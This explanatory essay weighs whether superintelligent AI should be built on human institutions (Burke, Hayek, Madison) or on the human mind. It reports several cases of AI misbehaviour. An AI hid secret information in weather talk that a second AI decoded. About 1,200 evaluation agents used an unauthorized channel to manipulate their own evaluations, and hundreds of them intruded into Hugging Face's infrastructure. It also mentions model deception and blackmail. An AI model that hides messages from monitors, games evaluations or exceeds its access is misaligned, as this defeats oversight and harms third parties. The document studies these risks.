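# Should superintelligent AI be modeled on human minds and institutions?

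## What the question asks

A superintelligence is a system, so far hypothetical, that would be far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some writers argue that its designers should learn from human minds, organizations and societies, since these were the most capable intelligent systems before AI. Others reply that human arrangements work because of traits that a superintelligence would not share, so copying them would mostly give designers a false sense of safety.

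### Superintelligence and its three kinds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) gave an early and influential definition of superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds at almost everything, from original scientific work to sound judgment and dealing with people. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but in Bostrom's view they are not intellects, and they do much worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

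Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, rejects that exclusion. In a November 2025 talk, he described corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as existing superintelligences because they can do things that individual humans cannot, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). At the other extreme, *On visions of a good future for humanity*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical AI that outperforms every individual as well as entire firms, communities and societies.

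If Weyl is right, a designer who studies parliaments and firms is studying earlier examples of the same kind of thing. On Bostrom's definition, the same designer is drawing an analogy, reasoning from a familiar case (the source) to an unfamiliar one (the target). An analogy fails when there is a disanalogy, a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion. That judges eat and computer programs do not is hardly ever a disanalogy. A program's ability to run as a thousand identical copies may well be one if the conclusion is that the threat of punishment would restrain it. Most writers on AI reserve "superintelligence" for the stricter sense. A firm or a research community has collective intelligence, the ability of a group to solve problems that none of its members could solve alone.

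In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. One of them, speed superintelligence, does what a human mind can do, but much faster. His example, which Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is an emulation on hardware that runs it ten thousand times faster than a biological brain. An emulation is a working copy of a human brain in software. This one could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, because four hours on the clock would give it about four and a half years of uninterrupted work.

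The reference pages of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, define a collective superintelligence as a group of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. No current group meets this definition. Corporations come closest, according to AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone, which no individual could do, because the work can be divided into many tasks that are each small enough for one person.

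A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks on a different level, somewhat as humans do compared with other animals. To illustrate the difference, AISafety.info says that if ten thousand average physicists had worked together to invent general relativity, they would probably have failed where Einstein succeeded.

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only slightly sooner than one. The notes also report Bostrom's view that each of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, so that in the long run all of them could carry out the same tasks. People have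 long experience running large groups but none with a mind ten thousand times faster than their own.

### Which human systems, and for what

The smallest possible model is the individual human mind. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom credits humanity's dominant position on Earth to the ingenuity of its brains, which makes the brain an obvious thing to study. Copying the mind could mean copying the brain's machinery, which Bostrom thought in 1998 would take powerful hardware, the right learning rules, an adequate starting architecture and a rich supply of sensory input. It could instead mean giving a machine the character of a good person.

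The next candidate is the organization, such as a firm, laboratory or ministry, in which many people divide a task too large for any one of them. Weyl's example is Kaizen, a system that Japanese manufacturers adopted after the Second World War. Factory workers who received selected information about the wider production process became better at improving their own step. Weyl pointed out that nobody can teach every line worker everything about a car, so managers have to bet on which information matters most.

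The largest candidate is civilization as a whole, which the Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of a book on cooperation and technology, already counts as a superintelligence. Institutions hold organizations and civilizations together. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that shapes how members of a group act, such as a court, a market or peer review (in which scientists judge one another's papers before publication). Civilization is also multipolar, meaning that it contains several powers and none can dominate the rest. The opposite is a singleton, a single decision-maker that no rival can check. Writers who expect a superintelligence to become a singleton tend to look for quite different things in human history than writers who expect a multipolar world.

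The claim that any of these systems should "inform the design" of a superintelligence can mean four things, and disputes about it often go wrong because people have different meanings in mind.

The proposal to model AI on human minds and institutions may be advice on how to make the system capable. Kaizen, the practice of continuous improvement, and the learning rules of the brain are both lessons of this kind. Such lessons can serve good or bad purposes, just as a well-run factory can make ambulances or land mines.

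The question may be about what should motivate the system. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model, Claude, and the company uses the text in training. It refers to Claude's "character", a word people ordinarily use for one another.

Which external rules should constrain the system is a separate matter, because rules can work on agents whose motives nobody trusts. The Foresight Institute chapter uses the U.S. Constitution as its example. The framers gave each official only the power the job required and set institutions against one another, accepting that government would be slower and less efficient.

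Finally, human history may supply warnings. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, another essay on LessWrong, retells Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire, in which a few hundred Spaniards captured the emperor Atahualpa and exploited a civil war. The essay argues that an artificial superintelligence would have a far larger advantage in foresight than Pizarro had. A writer can rely heavily on history for warnings and still think human institutions are useless as a template for AI.

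A court shows how someone can accept some of the four and reject others. A designer might want AI systems with power over people's affairs to work under rules like a court's, with reasons on the record and an appeal to someone who had no part in the first decision. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes something close to this for AI systems that act as editors of scientific journals, and adds that appeals may reproduce the original bias unless they are genuinely independent. The same designer may see no reason to give the machine a judge's motives. A human judge cares about a good name among colleagues, and human institutions rely heavily on reputation. Törnberg observes that reputation has much less influence on an AI system that its operators can copy, replace or reconfigure. The designer may also think a courtroom is a poor model for raw problem-solving,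 because hearings are slow, and may still take a warning from the record of judges who served whoever appointed them. These views are consistent with each other, so the question "should AI be modeled on courts?" has no single answer.

### Alignment, agents and principals

Motives and rules both serve alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what the people it serves want or ought to want. These can differ, as when a patient asks a medical system for a dangerous dose. Alignment is distinct from capability. For groups of AI systems, Törnberg separates what a group can accomplish from whether it keeps to the objectives and limits that humans have set. A change that improves capability may leave alignment unchanged or make it worse.

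An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools and acting on its own. For example, an agent might look up trains, compare fares, buy a ticket and rearrange the traveller's appointments, whereas a chatbot that only answers a question about train times is not an agent in this sense.

Economists use the word "agent" more broadly, for anyone who acts on behalf of somebody else, the principal. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting an agent who knows more than you to act in your interest. A homeowner who hires a builder has this problem, because only the builder knows what is behind the plaster. The Foresight Institute chapter lists the remedies open to a principal: choose the agent with care, inspect its inner workings, restrict what it may do, explain the request, reward cooperation and monitor the effects. Each remedy has weaknesses. For instance,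 restricting an agent's access may not stop it from misusing the access it has if it gains by doing so, so the principal must look at incentives too. The chapter argues for using several remedies at once, so that the strengths of one can cover the weaknesses of another.

Contracts between people cannot provide for every situation, and custom fills the gaps. People refuse to hire someone who has broken an agreement, and the prospect of shame keeps many from breaking one. Humans are also fairly bad at hiding what they feel. According to the chapter, designers will find it difficult to give machines equivalent restraints. It cites an experiment by De Witt and colleagues, who gave an AI system some unfavourable inside information about Microsoft, told it to keep this secret, and allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked whether to invest in Microsoft, the system mentioned clouds on the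 horizon. A human reader found this merely odd, but a second AI system worked out the hidden news and based its investment advice on it. Monitoring is not much of a remedy if the principal cannot tell that a message has passed.

### Why the question now bears on practice

For a long time, this question was about machines that nobody knew how to build. Superintelligence in the strict sense has not been built yet, but as of late 2026 the two main ingredients of the most capable AI systems are known, and both relate to the human minds and institutions proposed as models.

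Companies train large AI models on enormous amounts of text, mostly written by people, and then refine them for particular tasks. Improvements in capability increasingly come from this refinement, called post-training, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international scientific assessment. Some training material comes from the models themselves. Claude, for example, uses its constitution to construct many kinds of training data for itself, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. Still, a great deal of human thought and habit enters these systems before any designer decides whether it should. How closely the systems resemble people as a result is an empirical question. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) connects reports of deception, threats and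 blackmail by language models with patterns of human interaction that the models have learned.

The other ingredient is teamwork. Companies now often run many agents together on one job, and such groups can organize themselves in ways that nobody planned. Törnberg describes a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI were supposed to work in isolation, but found an unauthorized channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. This coordination made the group both more capable and less aligned. The agents shared discoveries, divided up tasks, developed their own conventions, and achieved results that isolated agents would probably not have reached. They also organized efforts to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 of them took part in an unauthorized intrusion into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that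 hosts AI models, to get information about the evaluation system.

AI agents already serve as authors and reviewers in experimental scientific venues. Whoever runs such a venue must either adopt the procedures of human peer review or devise others. This is a small-scale version of the question of whether to model superintelligent AI on human institutions, though it involves systems well short of superintelligence.

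### The positions

People who worry about superintelligence also disagree with one another on this question. The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Mark Miller debated its risks in *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, a Foresight Institute Radio episode that its producers subtitled "Similar premises, opposite conclusions".

Some people want to build on civilization by extending its existing checks and habits of voluntary cooperation to AI systems as they arrive, so that no single system dominates. Others want to model AI on the human mind, either on how people learn or on what good people care about. Critics of both approaches hold that a superintelligence would differ so much from humans in speed, number and quality of thought that lessons from human systems would mislead its designers. Törnberg takes a conditional view, that human institutions supply hypotheses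 and that experiments must test them by comparing similar groups of AI agents under different rules.

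## The case for building on civilization

The writers who want to build on civilization share an argument about how much a designer can know. A convenient name for it is the arrogance argument, because it accuses the designer of overrating what one person or one team can work out, although its best-known authors use other words, such as "conceit". It runs as follows:

1. Civilization solves problems that no individual can solve.
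2. For centuries clever people have tried to exploit its rules for their own ends, and the rules now in force have survived those attempts.
3. Nobody fully knows why the rules work.
4. A designer who starts afresh therefore discards knowledge that nobody could have written down.
5. So the fresh design bears the burden of proof.

A fresh design may still turn out better, since the conclusion only settles who has to produce the evidence. Someone who wants to replace juries with a computer program must show that the program does better, while a defender of juries need only point out that they have lasted. The argument depends most on the third premise, because a designer who knew exactly why juries work could apply the same principle without a jury.

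### Burke and Hayek

Edmund Burke, an Irish-born member of the British House of Commons, made the argument against the French revolutionaries in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He held that nobody can learn the science of government from first principles, because it takes more experience than anyone gains in a lifetime. He thought people should pull down a structure that has served tolerably well for ages only "with infinite caution". He distrusted simple constitutions most of all, because human nature is intricate and the purposes of society are complex. In his view, anyone who boasts of inventing a simple one does not know their trade.

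Burke illustrated the fourth premise with the image of a bank. Each person's "private stock of reason" is small, he wrote, and people do better to draw on the accumulated capital of nations and ages. He even defended prejudice, meaning opinions that people hold from habit rather than reasoning. He thought that thinkers who examine an old prejudice usually find some wisdom in it, and that people can act on it at once in an emergency, when someone who had to reason everything out would hesitate. Burke comes closest to accusing reformers of arrogance when he describes those who treat their own speculative designs "as of infinite value" and the existing state as worth nothing. He says such people are indifferent to how well the existing state is run.

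Burke did not oppose all change, and he supported the American Revolution. He told the French that they still had the foundations and some of the walls of a noble castle, and could have repaired it.

In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), the economist Friedrich Hayek offered an explanation that Burke lacked of how rules could come to contain knowledge that nobody possesses. He argued that rules about property, honesty and contract spread because the groups that happened to follow them grew richer and more numerous than their neighbours. New rules arose by historical accident, much as new genes arise by mutation, and people copied them from one another. Nobody needed to understand the rules for this to work, and most people disliked them because they forbid things people instinctively want to do.

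On this account, the rules bring scattered knowledge into use. When a mine floods and copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and a plumber who has never heard of the mine uses less copper. No planning office could gather all the facts that millions of buyers and sellers act on. The "fatal conceit" is the belief that people can shape the world according to their wishes. Hayek's main target was socialist planning, but he was just as scornful of scientists who end their books on evolution by calling for human reason to take control from now on. He replied that reason is itself a product of the process they want it to direct. Someone who planned to build a superintelligence and put it in charge of the world would be attempting the same thing on a far larger scale.

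Hayek claimed less for tradition than his followers sometimes do. He wrote that an understanding of cultural evolution shifts the benefit of the doubt to established rules and puts the burden of proof on reformers, which is the conclusion of the arrogance argument almost word for word. But he did not think this understanding proves that market institutions are superior, and he accepted that reason may examine and reject traditional institutions, though only piece by piece. He also held that traditions, like cockroaches, can survive for a very long time without being good.

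He also argued that solidarity and altruism suit small bands whose members know one another, and that a society whose members treated every stranger as a neighbour could never have grown large. If he is right, the achievements of civilization owe less to good motives than to rules that work among strangers, and AI designers should copy those rules rather than the motives of a good person.

It is uncertain how much of *The Fatal Conceit* Hayek wrote. According to a reference article on the book, the historian of economics Bruce Caldwell thinks its editor, W. W. Bartley, may have written it. The idea is much older than either man. Adam Smith mocked the "man of system", wise in his own conceit, who imagines he can arrange people as easily as a hand arranges chess pieces.

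### An aligned superintelligence that already exists

The fullest application of this reasoning to AI is *Gaming the Future*, a book by Allison Duettmann, who heads the Foresight Institute; Christine Peterson, the institute's co-founder; and the computer scientist Mark Miller. It proposes that AI systems should join civilization as new participants. The Foresight Institute chapter cited earlier for its list of remedies against unreliable agents comes from this book. The book's starting point is an observation Miller made in a 2018 talk at the institute, *Civilization as relevant superintelligence*, that nobody yet knows how to align a highly general AI but people have long experience of aligning organizations.

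The three authors call civilization superintelligent because it combines the intelligence of people and institutions into a greater ability to solve problems. They call it aligned with human interests because it increasingly favours voluntary cooperation. Duettmann explains that people tend to agree only to what they expect to benefit from, so voluntary dealings move the world towards outcomes economists call Pareto-preferred, in which at least one party is better off and nobody is worse off. She cites a long decline in violence and gains in health and education as evidence.

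This is a looser kind of alignment than the word usually means. A mine and a power station may both gain from a sale of coal while the smoke harms people downwind who had no say in it. Duettmann herself calls the link between voluntary dealings and mutual benefit a rule of thumb, and institutions such as pollution law exist largely because the rule has exceptions.

The authors think civilization is safe partly because it has no single goal. An AI system built to optimize would have a utility function, a formula that ranks every possible outcome and that the system tries to maximize. If the formula is slightly wrong, a powerful enough system will use all its power to pursue the wrong outcome. In their view, civilization has a general direction but no such formula. It is a negotiated compromise that lets people pursue very different aims. The authors compare civilization to seL4, a small operating-system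 core that enforces a few simple rules and lets specialized programs work together without sharing a purpose. Borrowing a phrase from Hayek, they call it a "fatal conceit" to think that anyone could design an intelligent system in detail that would do better than such a framework.

They conclude from this that people need not worry much about what AI systems want, as long as those systems can get it only through voluntary dealings. A machine that seeks resources, for example, is harmless if it has to buy them. The argument depends on making AI systems unable to use force or fraud, so the book gives much of its space to computer security and defence against physical attack.

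The arrangement also depends, as the proposal acknowledges, on each participant staying small compared with the rest. A small participant has good reason to uphold the rules because they let it benefit from everyone else's efforts. That reason could vanish if one participant grew until the rest of the world was not much bigger than itself. The plan is therefore a way to keep the world multipolar, and it offers little help once a singleton has formed.

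They also argue against trying to build a benevolent singleton, even if someone could get its values right. Several states have nuclear weapons. If one of them believed that a rival's AI was about to take over the world, it would have a motive to strike first, even if such an AI was impossible. A project to replace the existing order therefore creates danger before it has produced anything, while gradual change within that order gives existing powers less to fear. Neither Hayek nor Burke made quite this argument, and it would hold even if both of them were wrong.

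### Madison's divided powers

The book's main precedent is the U.S. Constitution. The book quotes famous lines about men and angels, which it attributes only loosely to James Madison. They come from an essay published in a New York newspaper in February 1788 as part of the campaign to ratify the Constitution. Both Madison and Alexander Hamilton claimed to have written the essay, but the internal evidence favours Madison.

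In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison argued that written limits on each branch of government had proved inadequate, so the government's internal structure would have to keep each branch in its place. He wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others or setting their pay. He also wanted each officeholder to have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist intrusion by other branches: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Rival interests would make up for "the defect of better motives". For example, a senator who enjoys being important will defend the Senate's powers whether or not she admires the Constitution.

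In a republic the legislature is the strongest branch, so Madison splits it in two and strengthens the executive. He then divides power again, between the states and the federal government, which gives what he calls a "double security."

The end of the essay, which the book does not discuss, is even more directly relevant to AI. Madison sees only two ways to prevent a majority from oppressing a minority. One is to create a will independent of society, such as a hereditary king. He thinks this is a poor safeguard, because such a power may side with the oppressors or turn against everyone. The other is to have so many different interests in society that an unjust majority can hardly form. A benevolent singleton is an example of the first and a multipolar world of the second, so Madison's reasons for distrusting kings apply to the singleton with little change.

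Madison's scheme is harder to apply to AI than the book suggests. Right after the lines about angels, he writes that the primary control on a government is its dependence on the people, and he calls the other checks "auxiliary precautions". Voters can dismiss a president, but AI systems that checked one another without depending on people for their positions would have only the auxiliary precautions.

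The other difficulty is that the Constitution was itself a new design. A few dozen men drew it up over one summer, and Madison's essay treats the state constitutions as evidence, finding them far weaker than the federal plan. Burke could approve of the American Revolution because he thought the colonists were defending rights they had inherited. Still, anyone who cites both Hayek and Madison has to allow that deliberate design sometimes works, at least when the designers know the earlier attempts well and aim mainly to avoid tyranny. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson roughly accept this, writing that AI designers should give up on the optimal system and concentrate on avoiding the worst ones.

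### Techniques for making requests

Madison dealt with officials. The book extends the approach to every case in which one party asks another to do something, and its authors sort the available techniques in a table. Miller had published an earlier version with the economist Bill Tulloh. Miller and Tulloh (2016), in *The Elements of Decision Alignment*, noticed that economists who study employees and programmers who study software face the same principal-agent problem with almost no shared vocabulary. They set the methods of the two fields side by side. These are some of the entries:

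| Technique | A person asks a person | A person asks a program | A program asks a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Language | User interface | Abstraction (hiding detail behind a simple request) |
| Rights | Law, contracts | App permissions | Security |
| Incentives | Economics | Objective functions | Machine learning |
| Inspection beforehand | Accounting controls | The address bar of a browser | Formal verification |
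| Monitoring and feedback | Reviews, complaints | Bug reports | Testing |
| Trust and reputation | Trademarks | App stores | Trusted developers |

The benefit comes from combining rows, and Miller and Tulloh work through one combination. Some of the things an agent could do would help the principal and others would harm the principal, and the agent would gain from only some of each. The dangerous actions are those that benefit the agent and harm the principal. Better pay reduces their number but seldom eliminates them at a reasonable price. Restricting the agent's rights to the bare minimum would eliminate them, but in practice nobody can work out the bare minimum. Using both is more manageable, because the principal can leave the agent free to do many harmful things as long as it would gain nothing by them. For example, a house-sitter who has the key to the front door but not to the safe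 could still flood the bathroom, but has no reason to.

Banks apply the same idea by separating the staff who trade from the staff who record and settle the trades, so that fraud requires at least two people to conspire. Barings, a British bank, gave one trader, Nick Leeson, both roles, and he ruined it. Examples like this, in which a rule seems like needless bureaucracy until someone removes it, give the arrogance argument much of its appeal.

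It is doubtful that the table extends to a superintelligence. The house-sitter example works because the owner knows what a house-sitter might want and can list most of what one might do. Someone dealing with a much cleverer agent may not know what it wants or what it could do. Miller and Tulloh also note that people who design software, except in computer security, generally assume that a program means well, whereas people who write employment contracts assume that employees have interests of their own. An AI agent may be a program with something like interests, and the table has no column designed for that combination.

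The Foresight Institute chapter concedes that much of civilization's stability and productiveness rests on people's limited ability to fake, and it calls the prospect of agents without that limit frightening. This concession applies to several rows of the table. References, interviews and reputations are useful because keeping up a false front for years is hard and most people slip. If AI systems never slipped, these institutions could stop working without changing, and because nobody fully knows why they work now, nobody could predict which ones would fail.

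As a possible substitute, the authors suggest that AI agents with open source code could examine one another's programs and prove how the other side will behave, which no two people can do. They cite research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that such agents might cooperate where theory would normally predict betrayal. But behavior is much harder to prove for a large learned model than for a short program. The authors also mention the danger that, if the method worked, the machines might cooperate so well that they left people out.

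### Earlier leaps, and a humble machine

The book recommends that AI designers fit their systems into society. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a later paper by three researchers in a Google team (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), argues that designers have little choice, because great leaps in intelligence have always been social. An "intelligence explosion" usually means a runaway process in which a machine improves itself until it far surpasses people. The paper calls this picture of a single self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong". It describes earlier explosions as the appearance of new social units: primates living in larger groups, humans passing on knowledge through language, and then writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy as a whole, and the system was in that sense more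 intelligent than he was. The paper argues that language models continue the series because they are trained on the record of human communication. It adds that models trained to reason have begun to produce debates within their own reasoning.

The scribe illustrates the first and third premises well, but the essay oversimplifies the history. The researchers say that no earlier leap was an upgrade to individual mental hardware. Yet the primate work they cite is known for finding that species living in larger groups have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, so individual hardware changed there too. Even if every earlier leap had been social, the next one could be different. The researchers partly acknowledge this by making their forecast conditional on AI following the earlier path.

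Evans and colleagues propose "institutional alignment". Companies mostly align models by having people rate their answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and they doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They would rather define roles like those in a courtroom, which functions whoever serves as judge, attorney or jury. Governments would also run AI systems that audit other AI systems. A labour department's system might, for example, check a company's hiring software for discrimination. They cite the American founders in support, but Madison relied on more than roles. He wanted to tie officials' personal interests to the rights of their offices, so that they would have a reason to defend those offices. An AI auditor that fills its role correctly but has no stake in resisting pressure would be a weaker check than Madison had in mind.

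Glen Weyl, who sees firms and democracies as existing superintelligences, gives a different reason for keeping AI inside society. In a November 2025 talk reported by the Harvard Gazette, he argued that engineers who separate AI systems from people make them dangerous, because the systems lack the feedback that would keep them stable, and less useful, because they have no place in how people work. He also stressed the importance of common knowledge, meaning things that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, every onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but nothing changes until a child laughs. Weyl thinks social media have damaged common knowledge in the West and censorship has damaged it in China. To help repair it, he proposes Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that shows people which groups of opinion a post belongs to and where seemingly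 opposed groups agree. Evans and colleagues cite Weyl's work on plurality, so their arguments and his are better treated as one school of thought than as independent support.

In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) asks for humility from the machine rather than from its designers. He agrees that a superintelligence might well cause human extinction, but thinks people could design one to be humble, cautious and multilateral, so that it would seek the approval of others before acting. He compares it to a professor who knows far more about Kant than any student in the room, and who can either "arrogantly" insist on one reading or allow that a student may be right. He cites Burke as a precedent, since existing institutions have proved themselves over time and sudden change has effects that nobody foresees.

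His best argument concerns how risks add up. Suppose many agents each do whatever they calculate to be best, and any one of them can carry out a certain action alone. Even if ninety-nine in a hundred think the action would be a disaster, the one who disagrees will still carry it out. A rule against acting alone prevents this, even if every agent is brilliant and well-meaning. He adds that a superintelligence among others like it could not foresee everything, because predicting an equally powerful rival may take as much computation as the rival itself uses.

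Schwitzgebel says that such a machine could "probably" be designed, but he doesn't explain how to train humility into it or how to tell real humility from a good imitation. He offers ancient Daoism as a second model, and imagines a superintelligence that views people as a nature lover views wild animals. A reader, Jared Harris, objected that this attitude could lead it to preserve natural beauty at people's expense or to manage people invisibly, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

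### Where the argument is weakest

The second premise may reflect survivorship bias, the error of judging a method only by the cases that lasted. The institutions available for study are the ones that did not collapse. Societies that followed similar rules and fell apart left fewer records and have fewer admirers, and a civilization that destroyed itself would have nobody left to learn from it. Surviving exploitation also doesn't always mean that an institution resisted it. Some clever people succeeded in bending the rules, and their descendants now live under rules that suit them. Burke defended a House of Lords based on hereditary wealth and mocked the idea that twenty-four million people should prevail over two hundred thousand.

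There have been few independent trials. Hayek traces the market order to the ancient Mediterranean and mentions similar beginnings in Asia and Central America that strong governments cut short. He credits the later rise of Europe to weak or divided government. Some historians instead credit coal, colonies or unusually effective taxation, and there are too few cases to settle which explanation is right. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson recommend studying a longer list of constitutions, including those of Britain, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and postwar Germany and Japan, but several of these copied one another. The Japanese constitution also counts against the fourth premise. American occupation officials drafted it in about a week in 1946, for a country most of them barely knew, and it has lasted. They had older constitutions to copy from, which suggests that designers can carry over more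 inherited knowledge than the premise allows.

A harder objection is that the rules have served some people at the expense of others. The Constitution that Madison was defending protected slavery. It gave slaveholding states extra seats in Congress for the people they enslaved, and required free states to return those who escaped. Madison worried about one part of society treating another unjustly, but his remedy, a great variety of interests, did nothing for people whose interests were not counted. Hayek admires Greek and Roman law for its respect for property, but that law treated enslaved people as property. His theory makes the problem worse, since he says that groups with successful rules displaced other groups. From the perspective of the displaced groups, a civilization's spread is poor evidence that it is aligned with human interests.

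Animals are the nearest parallel to what people fear from superintelligent AI, because they already live among much more intelligent beings. The Foresight Institute chapter blames atrocities against animals on the lack of any voluntary framework between species. It argues that people have a chance animals never had, because they can set the boundaries before the stronger party arrives. It adds that even an AI superior at everything could gain by trading with people, since each side can specialize in what it does relatively best. But hens have a great deal to offer humans, and nobody bargains with them. A stronger party trades when taking is impossible or harder than trading, so the hope depends almost entirely on the boundaries rather than the gains from trade.

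Defenders reply that civilization need not have been just to be a safer starting point than whatever a small team would invent. People have sometimes corrected its failures from within, as when British abolitionists won over Parliament, although ending American slavery took a civil war. A designed superintelligence with a mistaken goal might allow no correction at all. This reply is a strong argument against building a single optimizer and giving it control of the world.

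The argument is weaker against more modest plans, which include most actual ones. A laboratory that trains a model on human writing, puts it under outside audit and also works on its motives has discarded very little. The argument gives such a laboratory a reason to be careful but no way to choose which institutions to copy.

The third premise can also be used against this case. If nobody knows why the rules work, we can't tell whether they will still work when some participants can copy themselves, never tire and perhaps never reveal what they are hiding. Civilization with superintelligent members has no track record, so proponents of that design also bear the burden of proof. A strict follower of Burke might conclude that the cautious course is not to build superintelligence at all, or at least not until weaker systems have operated under the old rules for some time.

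## The case for building on the human mind

Hayek and Madison looked for rules that would work whatever people's motives were. Other writers think AI designers should study the people themselves, for two reasons. The brain learns a great deal from little data, so understanding how it does this could help engineers build more capable machines. People are also the only generally intelligent beings known to come to care about others, so understanding how that happens could help engineers build kinder machines.

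### What a child learns from

Until language models arrived, the brain was the only proof that general intelligence was possible. Aidan Smith, a co-founder of the San Francisco laboratory Flapping Airplanes, still sees it as evidence that learning methods exist other than the ones AI companies now use, according to AIChief's *Flapping Airplanes*. The clearest sign that the brain learns differently is how little data it needs.

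An English-speaking child receives roughly 100 million words of language by about age 12, according to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares that total with the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3, a 2024 model. A token is a word or a piece of one, and in English it averages about three-quarters of a word, so Llama 3 processed some 11 trillion words, about 110,000 times as many as the child. At the child's rate of about 23,000 words a day, reaching that total would take more than a million years. The paper describes the gap as three to four orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000 to 10,000), but its own figures imply a much larger one. The gap has probably grown since then, as Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, a 2025 model, gives a total of about 36 trillion training tokens.

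The comparison somewhat overstates the child's advantage, because children also see, touch and try things out, and they start with a brain shaped by evolution. But evolution cannot have supplied much detailed knowledge, because the human genome could hold at most about 750 megabytes. Llama 3 also learned several languages and a fair amount of law and chemistry, which no twelve-year-old knows. Still, the child acquires fluent speech and common sense from a tiny fraction of the language.

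Researchers noticed the gap before language models became widely known. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and three colleagues, discussed Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops across ice floes to build an igloo. A DeepMind system had practised for about 924 hours of game time, nearly 500 times as long as a human player, and scored less than a tenth as well. The paper attributed the difference to what people bring to a new game, such as a grasp of how objects move and the habit of looking for causes, and argued that machines should have counterparts of these. Language models have since acquired a good deal of everyday physics and psychology from text without anyone building it in, so the paper's account of what machines lacked has held up better than its proposal for how to supply it.

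Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM Challenge have competed to narrow the gap by training language models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a harder track. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues added a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). The standard English text includes transcripts of conversation, subtitles from children's television and simplified Wikipedia articles. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the organizers want cheaper ways to train models, as well as models whose experience is close enough to a child's that experiments on them might reveal something about children.

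One of the main tests uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. The best entries learn much of English grammar from roughly as many words as a child encounters. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner of the harder track learned by guessing hidden words, and that its designers changed which words to hide as training went on. But a model that passes grammar tests still falls far short of a twelve-year-old's general competence. Wilkins reported in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (August 2026) that babies still learn language far more efficiently than the models do.

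Investors are betting that start-ups can make AI more efficient. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the start-up, which wants to train AI with less data and computing power, raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a $6 billion valuation, despite having no product. Another start-up, Flourish, was reportedly seeking about $500 million for brain-inspired AI that uses less energy. These sums show how valuable efficient learning would be, but they aren't evidence that imitating the brain is the way to achieve it.

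### The bitter lesson, and aircraft that do not flap

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, thinks the history of AI is evidence against imitating the human mind. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that use more and more computation have always beaten designs based on human knowledge. In one of his examples, the program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had spent years encoding how good players think. The same happened two decades later in the board game Go, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that used less of this knowledge and more computation.

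In these cases, Sutton sees researchers enjoy building in human knowledge, which helps at first. Then progress stalls, and a simpler method overtakes theirs as computing gets cheaper. He describes the mistake as building in "how we think we think". Anyone who wants to build a human understanding of objects or other people into a machine has to explain why the same thing would not happen again.

But Sutton objects specifically to giving machines the contents of human minds. He says he wants agents that "can discover like we can". Studying how the brain learns, while ignoring what any particular brain has learned, is roughly what he recommends.

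The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within a week. In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks (2019) pointed out that the neural networks then succeeding at image recognition contained much human design. Engineers had built them to look for the same pattern in every part of a picture, so a network that had learned to spot a cat on the left did not have to learn it again on the right. Sutton mentions this feature too, but treats it as a small remnant of human design. The two men disagree mainly about how much human ingenuity a method may contain and still count as general.

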